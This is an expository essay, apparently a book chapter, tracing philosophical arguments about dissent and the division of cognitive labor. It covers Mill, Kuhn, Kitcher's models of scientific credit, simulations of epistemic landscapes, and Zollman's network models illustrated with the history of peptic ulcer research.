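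Mill knew of two older ways to make people examine their opinions. Socrates questioned people who repeated accepted opinions, until they saw that they did not understand what they were saying. Medieval universities held disputations, in which students had to defend their own side and refute the other, although they took their premises from authority. Mill thought the education of his day had nothing to match either. He also wrote that if an important truth has no opponents, we must imagine some and supply them with the best arguments a skillful devil's advocate could invent.

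This is in tension with his demand to hear the other side from people who believe it. If a teacher's summary of an opposing view is too weak to do it justice, an invented opponent's arguments may be too weak as well. Mill seems to regard invented opponents as second best, since he says that where real dissenters exist we should "thank them" for doing what would otherwise take us much more labor. A devil's advocate who took up an unpopular view and worked on it for years, as Fleisher's entomologist does with her moth, would be more like a real dissenter.

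Mill does not oblige anyone in this chapter to become a dissenter. He does say that on the great open questions of practical life, such as property against equality, we should encourage whichever opinion is in the minority at the time, not merely tolerate it, but he does not say how much. Able people are scarce, and those who spend years defending an unlikely view cannot spend them working out the consequences of a likely one. How many dissenters a community needs, and on which questions, depends on what each additional one would add.

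## 1962 to 1990: From Kuhn to Kitcher's division of cognitive labor

Mill left open how many dissenters a community needs. The philosophers who came closest to an answer wrote about science a century later, and they first disagreed about whether scientists should dissent at all. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that researchers in a mature science normally share one framework, or paradigm, and solve problems within it instead of questioning it. As Viola recounts in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015), the Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that the history of science has been, and should be, a history of competing programs, and that the competition should start as soon as possible.

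Kuhn was less hostile to disagreement than this suggests. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) he lists five things scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in suggesting new findings. Scientists can share all five standards and still choose different theories. In the late eighteenth century, some chemists thought burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier and his followers thought they take up oxygen. The oxygen theory explained the changes in weight, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. The five standards didn't settle which of these successes mattered more, so each chemist had to decide.

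Kuhn thought it was fortunate that scientists had no shared rule for choosing a single theory from the evidence. If they had one, everyone who followed it would change theories at the same moment. Nobody would develop a new theory before it had proved itself, or keep defending the old one long enough to test the new one properly.

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who drew on Mill, wanted scientists to invent rivals even to successful theories. He argued that some of the evidence against a theory can be found only by working on an alternative. His example was the endless jittering of tiny particles in water, which violates the strict nineteenth-century version of the second law of thermodynamics. The heat passing between a particle and the water was far too small for physicists to discover the violation by measuring it. They recognized the violation by calculating from a rival theory,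 on which heat is the motion of molecules.

Karl Popper held that science advances by bold guesses and determined attempts to refute them, but he also saw a use for stubbornness. In his contribution to Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he wrote that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play," because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. He valued stubbornness in individuals but opposed the ruling dogma that he thought Kuhn was defending. Rowbottom, in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, suggests that both men were wrong to ask every scientist to behave the same way. A group can contain some people who attack the dominant theory and others who develop it, which leaves the problem of how many of each it should have.

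### The philosopher-monarch

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, credits Kuhn's essay with raising this problem and begins with a fable about the same chemists. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's theory to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment that reverses these figures. If every chemist believes and works on the better-supported theory, they all work on the phlogiston theory in the morning and all switch to Lavoisier's once the news has spread.

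Each chemist has followed the evidence, but a philosopher-monarch who could assign chemists to theories would never have assigned them this way. Because the evidence is so evenly balanced, the monarch would want chemists working on both theories and would be glad if some were slow to see which was ahead.

Kitcher thinks this can be true even when the evidence is lopsided. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proofs that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept defending continental drift, and their successors found that the continents do move. Du Toit's case has the same weakness as Mill's examples, since Kitcher picked a dissenter who everyone now thinks was right. Joseph Priestley is a fairer test, because he was wrong to defend phlogiston, and he did so long after nearly everyone else had given it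 up. Kitcher still considers it "no bad thing" for chemistry that Priestley and a few others gave the theory every last chance.

Because belief and pursuit are distinct, all the chemists could reasonably believe the better-supported theory while some of them worked on the other, as Fleisher's entomologist does with her moth. Kitcher replies that this does not explain why any of them would choose to work on the weaker theory. If a chemist's aim is to have true beliefs herself, she has the same reason to work on the better-supported theory as to believe it, because work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. Working on the weaker theory makes sense only if she wants the *community* to reach the truth and knows that others are working on the stronger one.

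Kitcher compares two ways of dividing scientists among rival options. In one, each scientist chooses the option with the most individual merit. The other, the community optimum, gives the group its best chance of reaching its goal. When the two differ, a community whose members each choose sensibly does worse than it could.

### A very important molecule

Kitcher develops this idea most fully for a choice between methods. Chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule, and they can either study X-ray photographs (method I) or build models by guesswork (method II). They all agree that method I is more promising, so they all use it. In Kitcher's story they are still working on the problem, because only method II could have solved it.

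The story resembles the search for the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick found in 1953 by building models. But they relied heavily on other people's X-ray photographs, whereas Kitcher's two methods do not help each other.

To find the optimum, Kitcher gives each method a return function, which states the chance that the method will succeed if $n$ people use it. In the simpler version, the chance is

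$$p_i(n)=p_i\,(1-e^{-kn}).$$

Here $p_i$ is the most that method $i$ can offer, however many people use it, and $k$ measures how quickly extra workers bring it toward that limit. The first worker adds the most, and each later one adds less. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work. If $N$ people are available and $n$ of them use method I, the community's chance of success is therefore the sum

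$$p_1(1-e^{-kn})+p_2(1-e^{-k(N-n)}).$$

The sum is greatest when one more worker would add as much to either method, that is, when $p_1e^{-kn}=p_2e^{-k(N-n)}$. Taking logarithms and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}.$$

Suppose there are ten chemists, with $k=0.2$, $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2=0.4$. The formula gives $n\approx 5.6$, and the best whole-number split is six chemists on method I and four on method II. The community then succeeds with probability 0.570, compared with 0.432 if all ten use method I, even though method I is better for any given number of workers. The tenth person on method I adds 0.015 to the community's probability of success, but would add 0.073 by working alone on method II.

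This gives a kind of answer to the question Mill left open. With these numbers, two people should both work on method I, and a third should work on method II. Ten people should all use method I only if it is at least about six times as promising as method II. A larger community can support more dissent, as can one whose methods respond quickly to effort.

Six and four is still the best division if the two methods succeed or fail independently, rather than only one being able to work. The probability of success is then 0.493. The assumption of diminishing returns matters more, and Kitcher considers another return function for methods that achieve little until enough people use them.

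### Scientists who want a prize

No monarch assigns scientists to projects, so Kitcher asks what they would do if left alone. High-minded scientists do badly if each chooses the method on which a lone worker has the better chance, because all ten then choose method I. They do no better if each looks at what the others are doing and joins the method more likely to produce the answer. A method's chances rise with the number of people using it, so newcomers join whichever method is already popular. If nine chemists had started on method II, the tenth would join them.

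One could simply define a rational scientist as someone who chooses whatever most improves the community's chances. Kitcher replies that this is an ideal of altruism, different from what philosophers have usually meant by rationality, and that real scientists are not so selfless. He therefore imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so a worker's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. For the ten chemists this gives the following figures:

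| On method I | On method II | Community succeeds | Each worker on I wins | A worker who moves from I to II wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.490 | 0.046 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.557 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.570 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.569 | 0.063 | 0.047 |

If all ten prize-seekers start on method I, the first four to switch to method II each improve their chance of winning, but a fifth would reduce theirs. No one on method II wants to go back, since that would lower their chance from 0.0551 to 0.0538. The group therefore settles with six on method I and four on method II, the same division the monarch would have chosen. Kitcher concludes that motives people often think corrupt science, such as the desire for fame and money, can help to divide its labor well.

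Prize-seekers do not always divide the work so well. If method I has a limit of 0.6 and method II a limit of 0.2, the best division is eight workers on method I and two on method II, which succeeds with probability 0.545, against 0.519 if all ten use method I. But when all ten use method I, each wins the prize with probability 0.052, while anyone who switched to method II alone would win with probability 0.036, so nobody switches. A prize-seeker considers her own share of a method's chances, which can differ from what she would add to them. In this example, the incentive to dissent is too weak where the unpopular method is least promising, even though the community would gain if two people tried it.

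Large communities can fall into a worse trap. Kitcher's second return function describes methods that need a critical mass:

$$p_i(n)=\frac{p_i\,(3n^2-2n^3/kN)}{k^2N^2}\quad\text{for } n<kN,$$

and $p_i(n)=p_i$ for any larger $n$. Here $k$ has a new meaning: it is the share of the whole community that a method needs to reach its limit. If $k$ is below one half, the community has enough people to bring both methods to their limits, and it should do so. If $k$ is 1 or more, everyone should use the better method.

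If $k$ is 0.4 and the limits remain 0.5 and 0.4, ten prize-seekers again split six and four. Both methods reach their limits, and the community succeeds with probability 0.9. But a hundred prize-seekers who all begin on method I stay there, so the community succeeds with probability 0.5 and each person wins with probability 0.005. Someone who switched alone would win with probability 0.0007, because one person can do almost nothing with a method that needs forty. Everyone would be better off if forty people switched, but nobody has a reason to move first.

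Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, because a director who can move a whole group of students to method II at once may make the switch benefit all of them. In this example a group of eight is enough. Each member would then win with probability 0.0052, slightly more than before, and others would gain by following one at a time until 44 people are using method II. Kitcher draws the somewhat uncomfortable conclusion that a little local autocracy can make a community more flexible. The example also suggests why small sects and movements may keep an unpopular view going when scattered individuals could not, though the same cohesion can keep a laboratory working on a bad idea.

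### Choosing between theories

Kitcher then returns to the phlogiston case. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, the first with probability $q_1$ and the second with a slightly smaller probability $q_2$. Both face unsolved problems. The result is worth $u_1$ if everyone works on the true theory and $-u_1$ if everyone works on the false one. Putting everyone on the first theory is therefore worth $(q_1-q_2)u_1$ on average.

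If the community divides, it can settle the dispute only when one theory overcomes its problems and the other, after a fair trial, does not. This is worth $u_2$, which is less than $u_1$ because some people have spent their time on the false theory. An unsettled dispute is worth nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. Then, if the community has enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better when

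$$p\,u_2>(q_1-q_2)\,u_1.$$

In the fable $q_1-q_2$ is only 0.02, so almost any reasonable values favor dividing. If $p$ is one half and $u_2$ is half of $u_1$, the condition favors dividing until the leading theory is 62.5 percent likely to be true, and unanimity beyond that. This fits the fable much better than it fits du Toit, who defended a theory that most experts thought very improbable. One reason is that Kitcher gives a settled dispute the same value however few people worked on the losing side. A community that assigns three of its hundred geologists to the minority theory surely loses less than one that assigns fifty, and a model that allowed for this would support small minorities more often.

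Selfish motives can help here too. Kitcher supposes that scientists want to be remembered as early champions of the winning theory. They then divide in proportion to the theories' probabilities, 51 out of a hundred to one theory and 49 to the other. This motive applies to moral dissent more readily than a prize does, since people still honor the early abolitionists.

Kitcher acknowledges how much he has simplified. In the molecule example, everyone can recognize a correct answer. In the theory example, a true theory may fail to overcome its problems, but a false theory never overcomes all of its own. A divided community may therefore remain undecided, but it never settles on the false theory. In both examples, everyone knows the relevant probabilities.

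The second of these assumptions can be relaxed to see how much depends on it. Suppose that a false theory overcomes its problems with probability $f$, and that settling on it is as bad as having worked on it all along. Dividing is then worth

$$p(1-f)\,u_2-f(1-p)\,u_1.$$

With the same values as before, dividing is still better in the fable as long as $f$ is below about 0.31. So the argument holds if the community makes some mistakes, but fails if the community regularly takes clever defenses of false theories for successes. The assumption that a community can recognize success is probably the hardest to carry over to ethics, which Kitcher took up in later work.

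### Rewards for coming first

Scientific credit, like the prize in Kitcher's story, usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first, and rivals get little or nothing even if they were only a week behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this apparently harsh rule distributes scientists among projects well. When the first success brings nearly all the benefit, society gains little by rewarding the second.

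In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg explain how Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chances of success. Marge sounds fairer, but the priority rule sends more scientists to the project with the better prospects. This is an advantage when both projects might succeed, because work on the weaker one is wasted if the stronger one also succeeds.

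The rule can also send far too many scientists to one research program, and in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examines several ways this could happen. He notes that funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation sometimes pay people to enter neglected areas, though he thinks their influence is tiny compared with that of an imaginary planner in full control. Viola puts more weight on hiring and training. Changing methods in mid-career is hard, so a field's division of labor depends heavily on whom it trains and appoints. If a department hires only followers of the dominant school, its research will follow that school for a generation, whatever prizes it offers later.

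Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, finds a different fault. The priority rule gives scientists little reason to repeat one another's experiments, since the credit has already gone to somebody else. Kitcher and Strevens can overlook this because their models assume that every reported success is real. If many published findings are false, however, a community also needs people who check them, and rewarding only those who are first discourages that work. The critics Mill describes, who try to refute accepted opinions, would often get no credit under such a rule.

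Fairer rewards would not necessarily produce better research. In *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, Kleinberg and Oren show that a community can become more productive when certain questions or researchers get more credit than they seem to deserve. An extra reward for working on a neglected question would be unfair in this sense, but in the example where none of the ten chemists would leave method I, it could have led two of them to switch.

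### What the scientists would have to know

A prize-seeker in Kitcher's model must know how many people are using each method and how each method's chance of success changes as more people use it. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists know either, and they used computer simulations to see what happens when scientists don't.

They first limited what scientists could see of one another's work. They scattered 500 simulated scientists at random over a square surface, 35 units on a side, whose opposite edges were joined. Distance represented difficulty of communication. The scientists chose between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, but one was harder because it needed more workers to reach that maximum. Each scientist counted only the colleagues within a certain radius and chose the project where their own contribution seemed greatest. At a radius of about 24 units,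 where everyone could see everyone else, the scientists divided themselves well between the projects. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one.

This happens because scientists who see few colleagues think both projects are short of workers, which makes the easier project look like the better one to join. The ten chemists would make the same mistake if each thought they were working alone. A lone worker has a 0.091 chance of success with method I and 0.073 with method II, so all ten would choose method I.

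Muldoon and Weisberg also consider whether scientists could treat the colleagues they see as a sample of the field. They think the sample would be biased, since scientists mostly talk to others working on similar problems. Even a fair sample would give only proportions, while the calculation needs absolute numbers.

In a second set of simulations, all the scientists could see one another but differed in how easy they thought each project was, though their estimates were right on average. The share of scientists on the wrong project rose from 1 percent to 7 percent as the estimates spread out, and it reached almost 12 percent when one project was much easier than the other. Too many scientists chose the easier project in these runs, but when there were only 50 scientists, too few did.

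This second result does less damage than the first. In the table above, moving one chemist too many to method I lowers the community's chance of success from 0.570 to 0.557, and moving two lowers it to 0.531, which is still far above 0.432. Disagreement about a project's prospects can even be useful. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's observation that scientists who disagree about which method is best will spread themselves over several methods even if no prize is offered, although scientists could still all make the same mistake.

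Muldoon and Weisberg also question what the probabilities mean. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to explain combustion, so in one sense its chance of success was always zero. They conclude that the probabilities must be scientists' own estimates, and they see no reason for those estimates to agree. Kitcher had partly anticipated this. He describes the probabilities as relative to what the community currently knows, which might include how often each method had worked on similar molecules. He answers the complaint that scientists don't think in such numbers by saying that they often have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded or neglected. He adds that philosophers idealize judgments of evidence in the same way. But the first simulations show that a rough sense is not good enough if it comes from a small circle of colleagues.

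Kitcher claimed that ten chemists do better split between methods than all using the same one. This compares only the outcomes, so it assumes nothing about how the chemists behave. Muldoon and Weisberg accept it and agree that scientific communities are often right to spread their effort across approaches. They criticize the further claim that self-interest will produce this split. Kitcher said only that it could under certain conditions, and he thought it would be very surprising if the existing institutions of science turned out to be the best ones. Strevens used models of this kind to explain and defend an actual rule, so the criticism weakens his position more. A community that wants dissenters cannot rely on ambition alone, and may also have to tell its members which options nobody is trying.

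### Mavericks and followers

The scientists in Kitcher's model choose from a short list of methods and stop when somebody finds the answer. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon argue that this model suits a race, such as the one for the structure of DNA, but that most research is more open-ended. They represent a research topic as a landscape. Each location is an approach to the topic, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn from that approach. Their simulated scientists cannot see the whole landscape and have to explore it. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon report that groups of mavericks did far better than other groups, and that adding a few mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive.

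Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that the second finding depended on errors in the program. Had it held, it would have been an excellent argument for dissent, because it would have meant that dissenters improve the work of people who do not join them. The program was supposed to let a follower return to an explored location only if it was better than the present one, but it also allowed a return if it was equally good. On flat ground, most followers therefore stepped back and forth between two squares forever. Once Alexander and colleagues had corrected this, mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the important locations by themselves and 21 percent when fifty mavericks joined them. The mixed group as a whole did better only because of what the mavericks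 found.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "division of cognitive labor" and do not conclude that diversity is useless. People may work on different projects, as Kitcher's chemists do, or they may choose projects in different ways, as mavericks and followers do. Kitcher's chemists all choose in the same way, so his argument does not require unusual personalities and is unaffected by the errors in the program. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015), Thoma built another landscape model, in which a mixture of explorers and followers does help. The benefit disappears in that model if scientists are too reluctant to change topics or know too little about work unlike their own.

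Kitcher's model does not include that condition. His chemists know each method's prospects from the start and learn nothing more until somebody succeeds. Real researchers revise their estimates as they see their own and other people's results, so how long they stay divided among methods depends on whose results they hear about. Zollman's network models start from this dependence.

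## 1998 to 2010: Zollman and the benefit of transient diversity

Zollman's main example of a field that agreed too early is the study of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine whose major cause is a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Researchers proposed a bacterial cause in 1875, around the time others first blamed excess stomach acid, and by 1900 at least four of them had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans or other mammals. Both ideas had some success in treatment. Antacids relieved ulcer symptoms from 1915, and the first report of a successful antibiotic treatment appeared in 1951.

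In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living in it. He concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. But he had used a stain that shows tissue structure well and spiral bacteria poorly. For the next two decades hardly anyone looked for a bacterial cause of ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, by all reports very successfully, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined him.

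The Australian pathologist Robin Warren used a silver stain, which does show the bacteria. According to *Managing dangerous liaisons*, a review of research on the bacterium, he noticed that curved organisms in biopsies dating back to 1979 tended to appear where the stomach was inflamed. He and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium in 1982, and when other doctors remained unconvinced, Marshall swallowed some. Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues (2026) report in *Helicobacter pylori* that Marshall said nobody else in the world could have given informed consent to the risk. He fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

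Zollman finds it hard to blame anyone for the delay. Each researcher had read Palmer's large, careful study, and the reports against it were smaller and weaker. If acid had turned out to be the cause, we would praise them for following the evidence. But he thinks the field might have found the answer sooner if fewer people had read or believed Palmer's study.

### How much Palmer's study explains

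This history is open to doubt. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contain the word "acid" or a related term. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others had failed to repeat their results. Surgeons could treat ulcers well by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and many doctors blamed stress. The search covers one database and one language, but it suggests most researchers had given up the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer's study.

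Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that ulcer researchers suffered from too little communication rather than too much. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients and drawn attention to the importance of silver staining. Palmer cited their paper. If more of his readers had known about the problem with his stain, they would have had good reason to doubt his result.

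Using Palmer to illustrate Zollman's model presents another difficulty. In the model, results mislead people by chance, as a fair coin may come up heads eight times in ten. Palmer's results were all wrong for the same reason, and examining another thousand patients with the same stain would have given the same answer. Further trials can correct for chance, but correcting a faulty method requires someone to criticise it. As Radomski and colleagues point out, the more widely a study circulates, the more likely someone is to notice what is wrong with it.

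They also doubt that anyone will easily find a better example. Scientists were slow to accept continental drift and Mendel's genetics too, but not because misleading results had spread too fast. The claim that open communication can lead a field astray therefore depends mainly on the models. The ulcer case supports the narrower claim that once researchers lose interest in a hypothesis, for whatever reason, they do little of the work that might show it was right.

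### Farmers who watch their neighbors

A bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates and does not know which is better. He can learn about a machine only by playing it, and every turn on the worse one costs him money. Statisticians began studying such problems in the 1950s with medical trials in mind. A doctor comparing two treatments wants to learn which works better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

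The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modeled a network of people who all face the same bandit problem. One application, from their paper *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), is a group of farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. Each season a farmer chooses a crop, sees how her own and her neighbors' crops do, and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The next season she plants whichever crop looks best. She never plants the other crop just to learn about it, and she draws conclusions only from her neighbors' harvests, not from their choice of crop.

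Bala and Goyal prove that if a chain of neighbors connects everyone, then everyone does equally well in the long run. The published version, Bala and Goyal (1998), concludes that if one option is better than the other, everyone ends up choosing the same one, but they may all choose the worse one.

Bala and Goyal show how this can happen with an example they call the Royal Family. Each farmer in an endless line can see their own field, the field on either side, and the same five fields, which belong to the Royal Family. Suppose the old crop succeeds half the time, and the new one succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse. The new crop is better, and everyone starts out 65 percent confident of this, so they all plant it.

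In the first season there is a chance of $0.4^5$, or about 1 percent, that the crop fails in all five royal fields. Even a farmer who succeeds along with both her neighbors has then seen five failures and only three successes, and her confidence drops to 45 percent. She goes back to the old crop, and so does everyone else, although the new crop did well in most fields. Growing the old crop produces no evidence about the new one, so nobody ever plants the new crop again.

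Without the Royal Family, the farmers almost certainly end up with the better crop. The reason is what Bala and Goyal call local independence. Two farmers are locally independent if nobody's field is visible to both. Provided such a farmer starts out confident enough, there is some chance $\lambda$ that she never sees a run of failures bad enough to put her off the better crop. With $n$ farmers like her, all independent of one another, the chance that every one of them gives up is at most

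$$(1-\lambda)^n.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the chance that every farmer gives up on the crop is about 11 percent for ten farmers and 1 percent for twenty. One farmer who persists is enough, because her neighbors eventually see her harvests and change their minds, and then their neighbors do the same. Independence helps here because one group's bad luck does not stop everyone else from trying the crop, whereas in Condorcet's theorem it helps because people's errors cancel out in the vote.

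### A researcher who never tries the better option

Zollman applied this model to scientists, with rival methods or theories in place of crops. In his 2007 version, the scientists know how well one method works and are unsure only whether the other is somewhat better or somewhat worse. In the 2010 version, which the rest of this account follows, they are uncertain about both methods and consider every possible success rate.

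He represents a researcher's belief about a method by a beta distribution, a curve over the success rates from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fix its shape, and they work much like a record of imaginary past successes and failures. The researcher expects the method to succeed at the rate $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After $n$ real trials with $s$ successes, as the lecture slides *Communication and Diversity* (2014) set out, she expects

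$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

Zollman gives the example of a researcher working alone who expects a success rate of 0.25 from the first method and 0.75 from the second. Starting counts of 1 success and 3 failures for the first method, and 3 successes and 1 failure for the second, would give her these expectations. The first method is in fact better, with a true rate of 0.8 compared with 0.75 for the second. She tries the second because it looks better to her, and succeeds in about 750 of 1,000 trials. Her estimate for it is then 753/1,004, which is still 0.75. Her estimate for the first method also stays at 0.25, because she hasn't tried it.

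She would switch only if the second method did so badly that her estimate fell below 0.25. Even if she did just ten trials before reconsidering, all ten would have to fail, which has about a one in a million chance of happening. She has made no mistake in reasoning, but her only false belief is about the other method, and she will never correct it through her work because she never uses that method.

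A colleague with different starting beliefs could change her mind. If the colleague tried the first method and reported about 800 successes in 1,000 trials, our researcher would raise her estimate for it to 0.8 and switch at once. Sharing results can therefore correct a bad choice, but it can also cause one if the results are misleading by chance, which is much more likely when the methods are hard to tell apart.

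### The cycle, the wheel and the complete network

In the simulations the better method succeeds at a rate of 0.5 and the worse at 0.499, and each researcher does 1,000 trials a round. The difference is so small that a single round is very weak evidence of which method is better. If one researcher tries the better method and another tries the worse, the worse one has more successes about 47 percent of the time. Each method would need roughly 1.35 million trials for a 95 percent chance that the better one comes out ahead.

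Zollman compares three networks. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of her two neighbors. In the wheel, one researcher at the hub exchanges results with everyone, and the others form a ring around her. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. With seven researchers, the cycle has 7 links, the wheel has 12 and the complete network has 21.

A made-up first round for seven researchers shows why the number of links matters. Three try the better method and four try the worse one. The table omits their starting beliefs because these have little effect after 1,000 trials.

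| Researcher | Method tried | Successes in 1,000 | Next choice in the complete network | Next choice in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | better | 512 | worse | better |
| 2 | better | 497 | worse | better |
| 3 | worse | 501 | worse | worse |
| 4 | worse | 506 | worse | worse |
| 5 | better | 471 | worse | worse |
| 6 | worse | 508 | worse | worse |
| 7 | worse | 495 | worse | better |

In the complete network, everyone sees a success rate of 49.3 percent for the better method and 50.3 percent for the worse, so they all choose the worse one. As they keep using it, their estimate of its success rate drifts down toward the true value of 49.9 percent, which is still above 49.3. Nobody tries the better method any longer, so the estimate for it stays at 49.3 percent, the result of one unlucky round. Only an unusually bad run with the worse method would make them reconsider.

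In the cycle, researcher 1 sees only her own results and those of 2 and 7. The better method is ahead in those results, so she chooses it, as do researchers 2 and 7. The other four choose the worse method, but three people are still testing the better one, and as their results accumulate they have a good chance of persuading their neighbors. The group as a whole has the same evidence as before, but it benefits because its members have seen different parts of that evidence.

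The wheel's results depend heavily on which researcher is at the hub. If researcher 5, who had only 471 successes, is at the hub and the others form a ring around her, all seven choose the worse method. If researcher 1 is at the hub, some stay with the better one. The researcher at the hub has the same effect as the Royal Family, although she only reports her results and gives no advice.

Zollman ran the simulations for 10,000 rounds, giving each researcher random starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 4 for each method. He counted a group as successful if every member had found the better method by the end. The cycle succeeded most often, then the wheel, and the complete network least often. The size of the differences changed with the gap between the two methods, and he warns against making much of it, but the order stayed the same. To check that the order was not peculiar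 to these three networks, he also tested every possible network of up to six people. On average, networks with more links succeeded less often.

Densely linked groups do agree sooner, whether they are right or wrong. Zollman had found the same trade-off between speed and reliability in 2007. A sparse network is therefore a poor choice if people need an answer quickly, or if the two methods differ so much that almost any group would find the better one. For instance, if the methods have success rates of 0.8 and 0.75, the worse one would be ahead after a thousand trials of each only about 0.4% of the time.

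### Why nobody explores

In these simulations the researchers always use the method that now looks best. A more patient person would sometimes try the other one, accepting probably worse results now for information that might be useful later. Zollman leaves such people out partly because scientists win jobs and grants for present successes, so he thinks they really are shortsighted when they choose a method. Even a patient scientist would also rather leave the exploring to somebody else, since she can learn just as much from a colleague's trials without accepting worse results herself. If they all reason this way, nobody explores, which economists call a free-rider problem.

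Kitcher's researchers spread out across methods to avoid competing for the same prize. In Zollman's model nobody competes, and a method works equally well however many people use it, so researchers who believe the same things choose the same method. They choose different methods only because they started with different beliefs or have seen different evidence, and open communication quickly removes both differences.

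*Communication and Diversity* points out that Zollman judges individuals and groups by different standards. He counts a researcher as rational if she updates her beliefs correctly and acts on them, but he judges a group by whether it ends up with the better method. Some of the apparent conflict between individual and group rationality may come from this difference, since a lone researcher who never tries the better method also fails by the group's standard. But Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks later showed that the conflict can arise even when both are judged by reliability.

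### Evidence that comes only from trying

The harm from sharing results depends on the assumption that people learn about an option only when somebody tries it. Weather forecasters, by contrast, see the next day's weather whichever forecast they trusted, so they can check how accurate each method is, even if nobody relies on it.

Suppose Zollman's seven researchers received 1,000 new results for *each* method every round, whatever they chose. Later results would soon outweigh an unlucky first round. If all seven saw every result, they would have 1.35 million results for each method after about 193 rounds, while a researcher in the cycle would need about 450. Sharing would only make them learn faster. In the actual model, sharing does harm because the results they share also determine which results they get next.

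Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains that groups can go wrong even with evidence that simply arrives, if people announce their conclusions but not their evidence. Suppose people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and saying whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth, and you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red." The first must have drawn at least two reds, so that draw and yours together contain at least as many reds as blues. The second speaker's answer is slight further evidence for red. So you say "red" too, as does everyone after you who reasons this way, even if most of them drew mostly blue.

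Economists call this an information cascade. A group could prevent it by having everyone show their marbles. This would not help Zollman's researchers, who already share everything they find but lack the results of trials that nobody carried out.

### Stubborn researchers

The complete network fails because its members change their minds too quickly, so Zollman next made them more stubborn. Popper had thought that science needs some dogmatic people, and in this model larger starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ produce them. Take three researchers who all expect a method to work half the time, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both set to 4 for the first, 10 for the second and 50 for the third. After 8 successes in 12 trials, the first expects a success rate of 0.60, the second 0.56 and the third 0.52. The third changes her estimate least because she behaves as if she had already seen a hundred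 trials, not because she started out more optimistic or pessimistic than the others.

Zollman used groups of seven and raised the maximum starting number step by step. The cycle remained the most reliable network up to a maximum of about 1,000. At about 3,000, the three networks did almost equally well, though slightly worse than the best network did at either extreme. At higher maximums the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the best.

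Stubbornness protects the complete network because one unlucky round can't change everyone's mind at once. People who believe in the better method keep trying it, and everyone sees their results. In the cycle, stubbornness does harm. A researcher with starting numbers of 1,000 and 6,000 for the better method expects it to work only 14 percent of the time. She needs to see about 2.5 million trials of it before she rates it above 0.499. If her six colleagues all use it and she sees all their results, this takes about 416 rounds. If she sees only two colleagues' results, as in the cycle, it takes nearly 1,250 rounds, and those two may need persuading first.

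Most of the cycle's additional failures were of a different kind, in which the group was still split between the two methods after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts this as failure because 10,000 rounds of experiments is already an extremely long time. He suggests that in the ulcer case, researchers who were both stubborn and badly informed might still be arguing today about whether acid or bacteria cause ulcers.

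### Diversity that ends

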